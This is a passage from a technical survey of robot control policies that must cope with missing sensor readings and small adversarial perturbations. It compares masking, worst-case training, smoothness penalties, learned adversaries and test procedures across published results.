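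*When Sensors Fail* (Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of memory on the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2D and Ant. In its model of outages, each sensor can fail by itself, and each of three groups of sensors can fail as a whole, as if its sensors shared a power line. A reading arrives only if both the sensor and its group are working.

| | Chance of failing at each step | Chance of recovering at each step | Share of time working |
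|---|---|---|---|
| Single sensor | 1% | 90% | 98.9% |
| Group | 55% | 90% | 62.1% |
| Both together | | | 61.4% |

The share of time a sensor works is its chance of recovery divided by the sum of its chances of failure and recovery. The paper calls its 60% figure a recovery rate, but the figure matches the share of time a sensor works.

The researchers replaced missing readings with zeros and added a mask to indicate which were missing. They trained every policy for a million steps with eight random seeds, then ran 100 episodes per seed. A feed-forward network, which uses only the current observation, often did best when all readings were available. With outages, every policy's return fell, and the feed-forward network's fell the most on average. A Transformer, which can draw directly on any observation in a recent window, had the highest median return on all four robots. Most of the recurrent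 networks, which compress the past into a hidden state updated at every step, did little better than the feed-forward one.

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues suggest that gaps disturb the hidden state of a recurrent network, whereas a Transformer can skip over them to an earlier reading. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers did not test it in isolation. One Transformer variant, which processes the variables' histories separately before combining them, did poorly throughout, so attention to the past does not guarantee good performance.

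Sensors in these tests had a 90% chance of recovering at each step, so outages lasted only about 1.1 steps on average, or 9 milliseconds for the walker. If each reading had gone missing independently 39% of the time, the average gap would have been about 1.6 steps. With these settings, a sensor that has just failed is more likely to work at the next step than one that is working now, although the paper describes its failures as persistent. A Transformer could nearly always find a reading that was only a step or two old. The experiment is good evidence that memory helps with flickering sensors, but it provides little evidence about sensors that stay dead for the whole episode. It also didn't include a policy that repeats the last reading, which might have done well on such short gaps.

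Other results suggest that memory doesn't always solve the problem. In *MEMBOT*, a small student project, Noronha and Liang (2025) removed a simulated robot arm's entire observation at random steps. They report that their policies keep up to 80% of their peak performance when half the observations are missing, but not on every task. With one kind of memory, the success rate fell from 95% to 9% at sliding a plate and from 82% to 7% at pressing a handle, but rose from 54% to 62% at closing a drawer. Without memory, the first two rates fell to 1%. Wendland and colleagues trained policies with and without memory on two small tasks, treating an intensive-care patient and chasing a partly hidden prey. Both kinds did much worse than a planner that used the environment's true dynamics and an estimate of when features go missing, although the same training methods had found the best policy when nothing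 was missing.

### How much return the outages can cost

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues also prove a bound on the return that a policy loses to outages. Suppose a reading has the value h and the policy receives zero instead. The input changes by |h|. If the policy's actions change by at most L_π for each unit of change in its input, they change by at most L_π|h|. If the expected return changes by at most L_Q for each unit of change in the action, the loss from that one step is at most L_Q L_π|h|. Adding up the discounted losses over time gives a limit on the average total:

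average loss ≤ L_Q L_π/(1 − γ) × Σᵢ (share of time sensor i is missing) × (average size of reading i)

A second term bounds how far a single run can exceed this average. This term grows when outages come in long bursts, while the average depends only on how often each sensor is missing.

With 17 normalised readings of average size 0.8, γ = 0.99 and L_Q L_π = 0.1, the bound on the average loss is about 53 if every sensor is missing 39% of the time. If one sensor is dead throughout and the others always work, the bound is 8, whichever sensor it is. The bound uses a single sensitivity L_π for all inputs, so it cannot show which sensor's loss would make the robot fall, and adversarial missingness is mainly about finding that sensor.

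The formula multiplies the two averages on the assumption that the mask is independent of the state. An adversary that sees the reading can break this assumption. Suppose a reading is 2 a tenth of the time and 0.1 otherwise, so its average size is 0.29. Deleting it at random 10% of the time contributes 0.1 × 0.29 = 0.029 to the sum. Deleting it only when it is 2 also removes it 10% of the time, but contributes 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, about seven times as much.

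Long outages can break the assumption even without an adversary. A missing knee reading changes how the robot moves, so if the reading is still missing a second later, the robot may be in a posture it would otherwise have avoided. The mask and the state are then related, even though the outage began by chance. The second term also requires that every pattern of outages can eventually follow every other, and a permanently dead sensor violates this condition.

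### When a gap is informative

Suppose a motor is hot 10% of the time, and its temperature sensor often fails in the heat. The reading is missing with probability 0.9 when the motor is hot and 0.1 when it is not. A hot motor with a missing reading (0.1 × 0.9) and a cooler motor with a missing reading (0.9 × 0.1) both have probability 0.09, so a missing reading raises the chance that the motor is hot from 10% to 50%.

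| How the agent interprets a missing reading | Chance that the motor is hot |
|---|---|
| It knows when the sensor fails | 50% |
| It assumes MAR and knows that the motor is hot 10% of the time | 10% |
| It assumes MAR and learns from the readings that arrived | 1.2% |

The last figure is so low because most of the hot readings never arrived. Suppose the penalty is 1 for stopping the motor and 5 for running it hot. An agent that puts the chance of a hot motor at 10% expects a penalty of 0.5 for running it, so it keeps the motor on. The true expected penalty is 2.5, so the agent should stop the motor.

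The engineer cannot detect the mistake from the records alone. The reading is missing 18% of the time, and 1.2% of the readings that arrive are hot. A motor that is hot only 1.2% of the time, with a sensor that fails at random 18% of the time, would produce the same records. The engineer needs outside evidence, such as a second thermometer or a bench test. A policy with a mask indicator sometimes does not need this evidence. If it trains on the real machine, where a hot motor lowers its reward, it can learn to stop when the reading is missing without estimating the temperature.

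Wendland and colleagues prove that if values are missing at random (MAR), an agent can update its belief state without knowing how likely each reading is to go missing. Every state that fits the observed features has the same chance of producing the gap, so that chance cancels out in Bayes' rule. The agent still needs these probabilities to plan. For example, a robot choosing between two corridors should know in which one it is more likely to lose its position signal.

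The worst-case mask of Stahlhofen and colleagues satisfies Wendland and colleagues' definition of MCAR, which requires each pattern of gaps to be equally likely in every state. An adversary chooses the mask to do harm, but that does not make it MNAR, because a fixed mask carries no information about the state. If the adversary removes the motor's temperature reading before the episode starts, the chance that the motor is hot remains 10%. The mask is still difficult for the policy because random training rarely includes it and the policy may depend heavily on the missing reading. An imputation model trained on complete data remains valid, but it can only recover what the other sensors reveal.

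An adaptive adversary sees each value before deciding whether to remove it, so the values it removes are generally missing not at random (MNAR). Unlike the failing thermometer, it can also change its rule for removing values, so learning what the gaps mean gives the agent no lasting protection.

Wendland and colleagues show that an agent can learn some kinds of missingness from data, including some MNAR ones, if it already knows how the environment works. The MNAR kinds can be learned only if no feature affects its own chance of going missing, which rules out the motor example, and each feature is observed at least some of the time in every state. A sensor that was dead throughout the recordings fails the second condition. In their tests, assuming the right kind of missingness produced near-optimal policies, while wrong assumptions could leave large errors in the estimated probabilities however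 much data the agent had. In the intensive-care task, one policy did nearly as well as the best one even though a feature affected its own absence, so a wrong assumption does not always lead to bad decisions.

### Gaps that someone chose in the training data

An attacker who can hide training records can create misleading gaps. Koyuncu and colleagues used such gaps in 2023 to hide a cause-and-effect link from an analyst who assumes MAR. In a simplified example, two yes-or-no variables agree in 80 of 100 records, 40 with both "yes" and 40 with both "no", and disagree in the other 20, ten each way. The attacker hides both values in 30 records of each agreeing type. The analyst now has ten records of every combination and finds no relationship, although every remaining value is correct.

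In a simulation with three variables, the researchers trained a neural network to choose which values to hide. Hiding 27% of all values this way removed the targeted link in every trial, whichever of several learning methods the analyst used, while hiding the same amount at random never removed it. On a real dataset with 11 variables, hiding 14% of the values this way succeeded in 70% to 100% of trials, depending on the analyst's method, compared with 15% to 100% for random hiding. In another simulation, however, two of the analyst's methods almost always kept the link, even though the attacker had hidden 70% of the values of both variables.

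Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Data Gap*, studied ordinary regression and the standard remedies for missing data. Their attacker tried to make an important variable look irrelevant, such as local income in a regression of Californian house prices. The analyst either dropped incomplete records, filled gaps with the average, estimated them by regression, or used MICE, a popular form of multiple imputation that estimates each incomplete variable from the others in turn. The table shows how far the analyst's results were from the attacker's target, relative to the size of the target, so 0 means the attacker succeeded completely. The attack used against MICE was designed for regression estimates.

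| Analyst's remedy | House prices, chosen gaps | House prices, random gaps | Wine quality, chosen gaps | Wine quality, random gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop incomplete records | 0.06 | 1.17 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| Fill with the average | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| Estimate by regression | 0.03 | 1.58 | 0.05 | 1.03 |
| MICE | 0.21 | 1.16 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

When the attacker knew how the analyst would handle missing values, the targeted variable stopped being statistically significant on every dataset tested. Hiding the same number of values at random never had this effect. In most cases the attacker hid between 4.5% and 18.1% of the variable's values, but had to hide 40.2% in the house price data when the analyst dropped incomplete records. MICE was the most robust method and kept the variable significant on the two datasets in the table, but it failed on the diabetes and German loan data.

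The researchers also tried two defences that score each training record for usefulness and discard those with the lowest scores. One made the income variable significant again after discarding 30% of the house-price records, but the other failed on the wine data even after discarding half the records.

Neither paper includes an attack on a reinforcement learning agent, but an agent that relies on an imputation model could have the same weakness. Suppose an engineer uses recorded walks to train a model that estimates the knee angle from the hip angle. An attacker who hides carefully chosen knee readings could make the two joints look unrelated, and the model would then return roughly the average knee angle whatever the hip angle. The damage would appear only when the knee sensor failed and the policy had to rely on the estimate. Checking the model's overall accuracy may not reveal the tampering.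 In one of the 2024 examples, hiding one coordinate in 8.4% of the records made it look irrelevant to a classifier, but accuracy fell only from 83.6% to 83.1%.

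## Training against missing inputs and against small perturbations

A mask indicator shows which readings are missing, but a policy learns to act without them only if readings also go missing during training. The simplest approach is to remove sensors at random. More recent methods choose the removals that hurt performance most. Research on ℓ∞ perturbations has similarly moved from simple attacks during training to attackers that learn alongside the policy.

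### Dropping sensors at random

*Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (2017) used Sensor Dropout to train driving policies in a car-racing simulator. The car had a laser scanner, a front camera and ten physical readings such as speed and position. Sensor Dropout switches off all of a sensor's features together, rather than single network units as ordinary dropout does. Three sensors give seven combinations in which at least one still works, and training began with all seven equally likely. Sensor Dropout also scales up the remaining features so that later layers receive a similar total input. Images supplied 87.9% of the features, so losing the camera multiplied the others by about eight.

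Training with Sensor Dropout made the policies rely on their sensors more evenly. The researchers divided how strongly the policy's actions responded to the physical and laser readings by how strongly they responded to the camera, so a ratio of 1 means equal reliance. The ratio fell from 1.65 to 1.28 with one learning algorithm and from 1.46 to 1.17 with another. The policies could still drive with both the laser and the camera blocked, but their final scores with every sensor working were slightly lower than without it.

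Skand, Pandit and colleagues (2025) tested random masking on a real robot in *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust to Sensor Failure*. A small network takes the joint readings and a vector that marks each sensor as present or missing. A separate network condenses each camera image into 512 numbers, and a Transformer combines the images that are available. The Transformer treats its inputs as an unordered set, so the robot can leave out a failed camera. During training, the researchers pick a random group of sensors, never all of them, and drop each one in the group with a fixed probability.

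This was tested on simulated robot arms with four image streams, colour and depth from each of two cameras. The table gives the average success rate over three training runs when one stream fails. For comparison, the first column shows a standard policy with no streams missing.

| Task | Standard policy, nothing missing | New design, no masking in training | Masking plus image reconstruction | New design with masking |
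|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 100% | 17% | 72% | 86% |
| Pick up varied objects | 83% | 18% | 62% | 79% |
| Stack cubes | 96% | 15% | 72% | 82% |
| Open a drawer | 81% | 19% | 70% | 79% |
| Open a door | 76% | 28% | 65% | 77% |

The second column shows that an architecture that can run with images missing helps little if the policy has never trained that way. Policies trained with masking kept about 70% to 80% of their normal performance when three of the four streams failed.

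For walking robots, Skand and colleagues also tried estimating the missing reading from the previous ten states. On Cassie, a two-legged robot, the estimates were accurate for the first five to ten steps of a simulated run but then quickly got worse, and the robot fell after about 250 steps. The researchers suspect that a wrong estimate leads to an unusual posture, which makes the next estimate even worse. Using 50 past states instead of ten made little difference in similar tests on a simulated walker.

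They then disabled joint sensors on the real Cassie and commanded it to walk 2.43 metres at 0.25 metres per second, which should take 9.7 seconds. A standard policy fell whenever a shin sensor was disabled. The policy trained with masking stayed upright even with all four tested sensors disabled, and covered the distance in 7.7 seconds. That is 27% faster than commanded, so the test is stronger evidence of balance than of speed control. Each result also averages only two trials.

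The researchers never removed a sensor from a motor-driven joint or one that the robot's underlying controller needed. The experiment therefore tests only the loss of sensors that the robot could plausibly do without, and an adversary would probably target the others first. Masking added little to Cassie's 70 hours of training, but it lengthened training from 25 to 32 hours for stacking cubes and from one hour to three for the simulated walker.

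### Choosing the sensor whose loss does the most damage

With random masking, Ant loses its most important sensor in only about one episode in 105. Stahlhofen and colleagues changed the probabilities so that training spends more time on damaging losses. They use Soft Actor-Critic, a learning algorithm that trains a policy together with a critic, a network that estimates returns. The algorithm gives the policy a bonus for varied actions, which encourages exploration, and it can learn from experience that earlier versions of the policy collected. Their procedure has four steps:

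1. At the start of each episode, draw one feature to remove. At first, all features are equally likely.
2. Replace that feature with zero and set its flag to 1 for the whole episode, while the policy trains as usual.
3. Every 5,000 time steps, run several test episodes with each feature missing in turn and average the returns.
4. Recalculate the probabilities so that features whose loss leads to low returns come up more often.

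If aᵢ is the average return with feature i missing, the new probability is

p(i) = [1/(aᵢ − l + c)] / Σⱼ [1/(aⱼ − l + c)]

Here l is a lower bound on the return, set to 0, and c = 10⁻⁸ prevents division by zero. Suppose a robot has three features and earns 100, 1,000 or 2,000 depending on which one is missing. The reciprocals are 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0005, so the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.09 and 0.04.

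The researchers removed features at random instead of always removing the worst one to avoid unstable training and forgetting. However, the formula no longer prevents these problems when a return reaches the lower bound. If the first feature's return drops from 100 to 0, its reciprocal becomes 100 million, and the other two features together are drawn less than once in 60 billion draws. A lower bound further below the actual returns avoids this. With l = −500, returns of 0, 1,000 and 2,000 give probabilities of 0.65, 0.22 and 0.13.

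The formula can also make a sensor go missing less often once the policy has learned to cope better without it. Suppose a policy in Ant earns 100 when one particular sensor is missing and 4,000 when any one of the other 104 is missing. The first sensor then goes missing in 28% of episodes. If training raises the policy's return without that sensor to 2,000, the share falls to 1.9%.

Stahlhofen and colleagues compared this method with uniform random masking on Hopper, Walker and Ant, which have 11, 17 and 105 inputs. They measured the return with the most damaging single input missing, averaged over five training runs. Their method did better on all three robots, and its advantage grew with the number of inputs. They call the worst-case return on Ant after random masking catastrophic. A policy can therefore still depend on one input even if every input was missing at some point in training,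 and averaging the return over all the masks can hide this.

As shown earlier, a gap between the two kinds of training must come from limited training or limited network capacity. Longer training or a larger network might therefore narrow the gap, but the researchers tested neither.

The evidence is limited. The experiments remove only one feature and compare the method with only one alternative, and the results appear as smoothed curves without a table of final returns. The results also omit the policies' performance when nothing is missing, so it is unknown how much, if at all, the extra robustness lowers performance on complete inputs.

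Testing every mask also takes many steps. If each test uses one 1,000-step episode, Ant requires 105,000 test steps for every 5,000 training steps. The table shows how the number of test steps grows if the adversary removes exactly one, two or three features.

| Features removed from Ant | Masks | Test steps per training step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 21 |
| 2 | 5,460 | 1,092 |
| 3 | 187,460 | 37,492 |

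Episodes that end in a fall are shorter, but averaging several episodes per mask would multiply these numbers again. The researchers plan to look for ways to estimate the scores that take less computation. Grouping sensors that share a cable would also shorten the list.

### When random deletion is the better teacher

In *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014) found the opposite for image classification. They compared classifiers trained to minimise average error over all random deletions with the worst-case classifier of Globerson and Roweis.

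For some types of error, this average can be calculated exactly, without generating any damaged examples. Take a linear policy with weights wᵢ and readings sᵢ. Each reading disappears with probability q, and the survivors are divided by 1 − q to keep the average input unchanged. The expected squared error is then

ordinary squared error + q/(1 − q) × Σ wᵢ²sᵢ²

The second term penalises large weights. Earlier, two policies both output 4 from five readings of 1, one with weights of (2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and the other with five weights of 0.8. At q = 0.2, the penalty is 1.25 for the first and 0.8 for the second. Random deletion therefore favours spreading the weight, but less strongly than the worst single deletion, which reduces the first policy's output by 2 and the second's by 0.8.

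The researchers tested their classifiers on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, with a growing share of the 784 pixels deleted at random. They tuned every method separately for each deletion rate. At a 50% deletion rate, training on the average reduced the error of three types of classifier by 40%, 47% and 60%. The best of these, which used logistic loss, beat the worst-case classifier at every deletion rate. The other two beat it only when many pixels were missing.

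The worst-case classifier used hinge loss, and the researchers did not test an average-case version with the same loss, so this comparison is not entirely clean. They still conclude that planning for the average case is better when features disappear at test time.

Both findings can be right, because each study tested its policies or classifiers on the kind of deletion that its preferred method prepares them for. Van der Maaten and colleagues deleted pixels at random, while Stahlhofen and colleagues measured the return under the most damaging mask. The policy with the higher average can have a far lower worst case, as with policies A and B in the section on threat models.

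The inputs also differ in redundancy. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so a digit usually remains readable after random deletions, but a robot may have only one sensor that measures its height. The worst-case classifier was also trained against an opponent that picks a new set of pixels for every image, which is far more pessimistic than losing one sensor for an episode. The adversary in Stahlhofen and colleagues' training is milder still, because it usually gives some probability to the less harmful masks.

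### Penalising sensitivity to small errors

The most direct way to train against ℓ∞ perturbations is to attack the policy during training, but this can stop it from learning the task. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2020 with PPO, an algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each update. Their simulated walker scored about 4,620 after ordinary training. When they attacked half of the training steps, it scored −11 even without an attack at test time, so it had not learned to walk. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* explains that attacks that are too strong can make the task impossible and leave the policy with nothing to learn from, while attacks that are too weak do not make it robust.

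They therefore left the observations in training unaltered and added a penalty for sensitive responses. For each state the robot visits, the method searches the ℓ∞ box for the observation that would change the action the most. If the policy has a single action with mean μ(s) and standard deviation σ, the penalty is

max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))²/(2σ²)

The bound on lost return described earlier motivates a penalty on the largest change in μ. Training balances the sum of these penalties against the return. For a linear policy with weights w, the largest change in μ is ε‖w‖₁. If ε = 0.1, the absolute weights sum to 4, and σ = 0.5, the largest change is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 and the penalty is 0.4²/0.5 = 0.32.

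A gradient search for the most harmful observation never moves if it starts at the true state, because the penalty and its gradient are both zero there. One remedy is to add random noise to the search. Another is to calculate an upper bound on how far the network's output can move anywhere in the box, and penalise that bound instead.

With the noisy search, the walker earned 4,912 without an attack and 2,468 under the strongest attack tested, where the standard policy earned 914. On Humanoid, a simulated robot with 376 inputs, the return rose from 884 to 6,074 under attack and from 5,271 to 6,624 without one. But too large a penalty lowers the return even without an attack. In a later test on Hopper, the strongest setting reduced it to 1,436, less than half of what a standard policy earns.

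### Training an attacker alongside the policy

A policy can also have weaknesses that smoothing cannot fix. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, show this with an agent in a small grid. The agent stores a separate action for every square, so it has no neural network whose responses could be erratic. An adversary that reports a neighbouring square instead of the true one can still repeatedly steer it into a trap. A policy with memory almost eliminated the damage, because this adversary followed a fixed rule that the policy could take into account.

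The researchers used this idea to build a stronger attack. If the policy stays fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP. It observes the true state, its action is the change to the observation, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore train it, without access to the policy's internals. Against a standard Ant policy, the best earlier attack reduced the return to 268, while the learned adversary reduced it to −872 by making the robot move backwards.

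Their training method alternates between training the adversary against the current policy and training the policy against the current adversary. The table gives the return without an attack, followed by the lowest return under six types of attack. Policies with memory use an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network.

| Training | Walker2D | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 |
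| Standard, with memory | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,696 / −513 |
| Smoothness penalty | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| Learned attacker | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 |
| Learned attacker, with memory | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 |
| Learned attacker, memory and smoothness penalty | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

Memory alone did little, but it helped when the policy also trained against an attacker. On Ant, which has many more inputs, the smoothness penalty made the largest difference. The same study repeated the simpler approach of training under a standard attack. This time the walker learned to walk, but its return fell from 4,058 without an attack to 733 under the strongest one. The approach therefore does not always fail completely, as it did in 2020, but it did not produce a robust policy in either study.

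*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) points out that alternating training also needs twice as many interactions with the environment, because the policy and the adversary each depend on the other's latest version.

### How much ordinary performance robustness costs

In *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2026) compared policies trained only against the strongest adversary with policies trained the standard way. Without an attack, the adversarially trained policies' return was lower by 32% on Hopper, 56% on Walker2D, 72% on HalfCheetah and 68% on Ant.

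They argue that this loss comes from the training process, not from a conflict between the two goals. Their theory assumes that the adversary can never alter an observation enough to change which action is best, so the best ordinary policy is also the best robust one. The three-state ring discussed earlier does not meet this condition. Even where the condition holds, a strong adversary can make every small change to many mediocre policies look worse, so training gets stuck at them. In one small example, training got stuck this way from about a third of the starting policies.

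Their remedy is a less destructive adversary, which looks for the observation that most changes the policy's action probabilities instead of the one that most lowers the return. The policy trains on these altered observations, with some standard training mixed in. The researchers compared this method with the smoothness penalty, with RADIAL, which uses calculated bounds on the network's output, and with WocaR, which estimates worst-case returns without training a separate attacker. Each entry gives the return without an attack, followed by the lowest return under six attacks.

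| Training | Hopper | Walker2D | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| Strongest adversary only | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| Smoothness penalty | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| RADIAL | 3,254 / 993 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,358 / 2,364 |
| WocaR | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |
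| Li and colleagues' method | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

The new method has the highest worst-case return on all four robots, and its return without an attack is at most 7% below that of standard training. Small adversarial errors still reduce its policies' return by a third to two thirds.

These scores also depend on which attacks the researchers tried. With the smoothness penalty and the same ε, the walker's return under attack was 2,908 in the 2021 tests but only 997 here. The lower figure comes from a newer attack, and the return stayed above 2,700 under the other five. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore tests every method against 2,328 attackers per robot, compared with 30 to 216 in earlier studies. It reports the agent that performs best under attack, so its results show what a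 method can achieve rather than what a typical training run produces.

Researchers are also changing what the agent learns from during an attack. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) starts with a policy trained without attacks. The agent then chooses its actions from altered observations but updates its value estimates using the true states, which are available because the designer controls the simulated attacker. Zhang and colleagues found in 2021 that training on true states made their agents worse, but they used a different kind of learning algorithm.

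Some defences filter a policy's observations without changing the policy. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark of attacks and defences, finds that several of these defences do more harm than the attacks. In a simulated motorway task, one standard policy was already largely robust, but two filters meant to clip outliers or detect attacks greatly reduced its performance. In a lunar landing task, attacks did far more damage, and defences that smooth the observations helped.

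If attacks are usually weak or absent, a single policy built for the worst case may be too cautious. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, instead train a small set of policies, each of which does better than the rest against some attackers. After deployment, the agent picks one policy per episode and gradually favours those that earn more. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each episode has H steps, the average shortfall per episode after T episodes, compared with the best of n policies, is at most

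2H√(n log n/T)

With five policies and 1,000 steps per episode, the limit is about 567 after 100 episodes and 179 after 1,000. A robot could learn this way if it can fail many times without serious consequences, but not if its first fall might injure someone. With missing sensors, this trial and error is unnecessary because the policy can use the mask indicator to choose the response it needs from the first step.

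### Flat responses and spread reliance

A smoothness penalty trains a policy to respond little to small changes, but not to spread its reliance across sensors. The two linear policies compared above receive the same penalty because each one's absolute weights sum to 4, but training with deletions favours the one with even weights.

A flat response limits the effect of a deletion only loosely. Suppose moving one reading by 0.05 never changes a torque by more than 0.02. If a deletion moves that reading by 2, which is 40 such steps, the torque could change by as much as 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. Even this limit holds only if the response is flat all the way from the true reading to the fill value. The penalty applies only in small boxes around states the robot has visited, which may leave out most of that path.

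Masking inputs during training does not directly protect a policy against small errors. The 2017 driving policy, trained with Sensor Dropout, lost only 10% of its score when the researchers added random noise to its sensors, while an alternative that trained one policy per sensor and switched between them lost 52%. But the two systems differed in more than Sensor Dropout, and random noise is much milder than an ℓ∞ attack.

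A policy that receives a mask indicator doesn't have to spread its reliance across sensors. It can depend heavily on one sensor while that sensor works and switch to another way of walking when the indicator marks it as missing. This may be the best solution if the sensor is much more accurate than its substitutes, but the policy remains sensitive to any error in that sensor that the indicator doesn't mark.

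A designer who expects both kinds of fault can remove sensors during training and apply a smoothness penalty to the remaining readings. The penalty should leave out the missingness flags, because they must be able to change the policy's behaviour sharply, and the fill values, because the software sets them and they contain no measurement error.

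## Testing a policy under both threat models

An average can hide a sensor whose loss makes the robot fall, and a weak attack can make a fragile policy look robust. A thorough test has five steps:

1. Measure the return without any disturbance.
2. Delete each feature in turn, or each group of features that would fail together.
3. Search for damaging masks that remove more than one feature or group.
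4. Attack the observations with ℓ∞ perturbations over a range of ε.
5. Report the worst case and the mean of each test separately.

The tester should run these steps on the complete system, including any filter or imputation model, and on several policies from separate training runs. Two runs with identical settings can produce policies that depend on different sensors.

### Single deletions

All the other results are compared with the undisturbed return, which can be too high in simulation. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) trained a four-legged robot with Soft Actor-Critic. It moved at 0.81 metres per second in simulation but only 0.04 on the real machine. The return also may not show whether the robot is moving. A simulated walker that stands still collects about 1,000 in a full episode, even if it doesn't use its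 sensors, so the tester should also record the distance travelled.

For the single deletions, the mask should stay fixed for the whole episode, with the same fill value and flags as in deployment. Suppose a policy earns 4,000 on Ant when any one of 104 sensors is missing, but zero when the 105th is missing. The mean over the 105 masks is 3,962, only about 1% below 4,000, while the worst case is zero.

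Picking the lowest result can make a policy look worse than it is. Suppose the policy's true average return is 4,000 under every mask, and single episodes vary with a standard deviation of 500. With ten episodes per mask, each average has a standard error of 158. The lowest of 105 such averages will typically be about 2.5 standard errors too low, so the worst case will appear to be about 3,600 even though no mask lowers the return.

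The tester can correct this by running new episodes under the chosen mask and reporting only those. For example, the tester could first run 100 new episodes on each of the ten lowest-scoring masks, which cuts the standard error to 50, then pick the lowest of the ten and test it again on new episodes. The result of that last test is an unbiased estimate for that mask, but it may still be too high as an estimate of the worst case, because another mask could be slightly worse.

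### Larger masks

Ant has 5,460 possible pairs of missing sensors. If exactly one pair causes the policy to fail, a thousand random draws have only about a 17% chance of finding it. Reaching 95% would take about 16,400 draws, three times the number of pairs, so testing every pair once takes less computation.

Running ten episodes for every pair would take 54,600 episodes. It is quicker to run one episode per pair and retest only the pairs for which the robot falls. If the robot falls in 2% of episodes even when the pair is harmless, about 109 harmless pairs will need retesting, and ten more episodes for each bring the total to roughly 6,600. This works if the fatal pair nearly always causes a fall. If it causes a fall only half the time, there is a 50% chance that the first episode won't reveal it.

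A greedy search takes even less computation, with only 105 + 104 = 209 masks to test. It finds the single sensor whose loss does the most damage, then the sensor whose loss adds the most to that damage. However, it can miss two sensors that back each other up, because losing either one alone does little damage. The tester should therefore add every pair of known backups to the list by hand.

### Attacks over a range of ε

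For ℓ∞ perturbations, the tester might set ε to 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 on normalised readings, and also to each sensor's actual accuracy. Random errors show how well the policy performs under ordinary noise. The tester then uses gradient searches and a learned adversary to look for the worst case. The tester needs to train a new adversary for each policy, because an attack that exploits one policy's weakness may not affect another.

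Each box includes all the smaller ones, so the true worst-case return cannot rise as ε grows. If the measured return rises by more than chance would explain, the search has missed an attack at the larger ε that it found at a smaller one.

Random sampling is a poor substitute for a proper search for the most damaging perturbation. For a linear policy with 17 equally weighted inputs, the most damaging of 20 random points in the ℓ∞ box lowers the output by only about a quarter as much as the most damaging point in the whole box. With 111 inputs, it lowers the output by about a tenth as much.

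When one of a machine's sensors fails, the others still have small errors. The tester should therefore repeat the attack under the most damaging masks, leaving the missing features and their flags unchanged.

### A denoiser tested on both kinds of fault

Yang and Xu (2024), in *DMBP*, tested the same method on both small errors and missing readings. They trained policies on recorded data, then ran them with an added diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise in small steps. This model estimates the true state from the current observation, the last action and its own earlier estimates. Errors could build up through those earlier estimates, so they trained the model on sequences in which it has to use its own output.

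To fill a gap, the model replaces the missing readings with random noise and gradually turns it into plausible values. At each step it restores the readings that did arrive, so the new values must fit them. This requires identifying which readings are missing.

In the table, a score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. Each entry gives the score without an attack, under an attack designed to change the action as much as possible, and under that attack with the denoiser. CQL is a standard method for learning from recorded data, and RORL also trains the policy to respond similarly to similar observations. Mixed data include recordings of less skilled policies.

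| Robot and data | ε | CQL | RORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 0.05 | 93.0 / 12.4 / 61.2 | 108.5 / 14.1 / 54.3 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 0.10 | 47.0 / 29.0 / 46.5 | 66.7 / 22.5 / 62.3 |
| Hopper, expert | 0.05 | 109.1 / 22.6 / 73.9 | 110.4 / 36.6 / 59.0 |
| Hopper, mixed | 0.10 | 96.9 / 32.1 / 88.9 | 103.1 / 51.6 / 97.5 |
| Walker2D, expert | 0.10 | 108.8 / 64.1 / 97.6 | 104.8 / 61.9 / 83.8 |
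| Walker2D, mixed | 0.15 | 79.9 / 19.7 / 78.4 | 88.7 / 81.9 / 90.5 |

The denoiser helped in every row, but not against every attack. When the attack instead looked for the observation with the lowest estimated value, adding the denoiser reduced RORL's score on Hopper with expert data from 79.8 to 59.4. Both attacks chose the worst of only 20 sampled points, so stronger ones would probably do more damage, although the attacker could take the denoiser into account when choosing among those points. The researchers did not normalise the readings, which makes a single ε hard to interpret.

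For missing readings, Yang and Xu removed one to five features, replaced them with zeros, and compared policies with and without the denoiser. With mixed data, policies that used the denoiser lost little of their normal performance. Yang and Xu tested the removal of each individual feature ten times, but when removing more than one, they drew only 30 random groups. The walker has 6,188 possible groups of five, so they tested at most 0.5% of them. This is reasonable evidence about random losses but weak evidence about the worst-case loss. Each episode also began with a complete observation, which makes the task easier than starting with a failed sensor.

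### Policies that use less information

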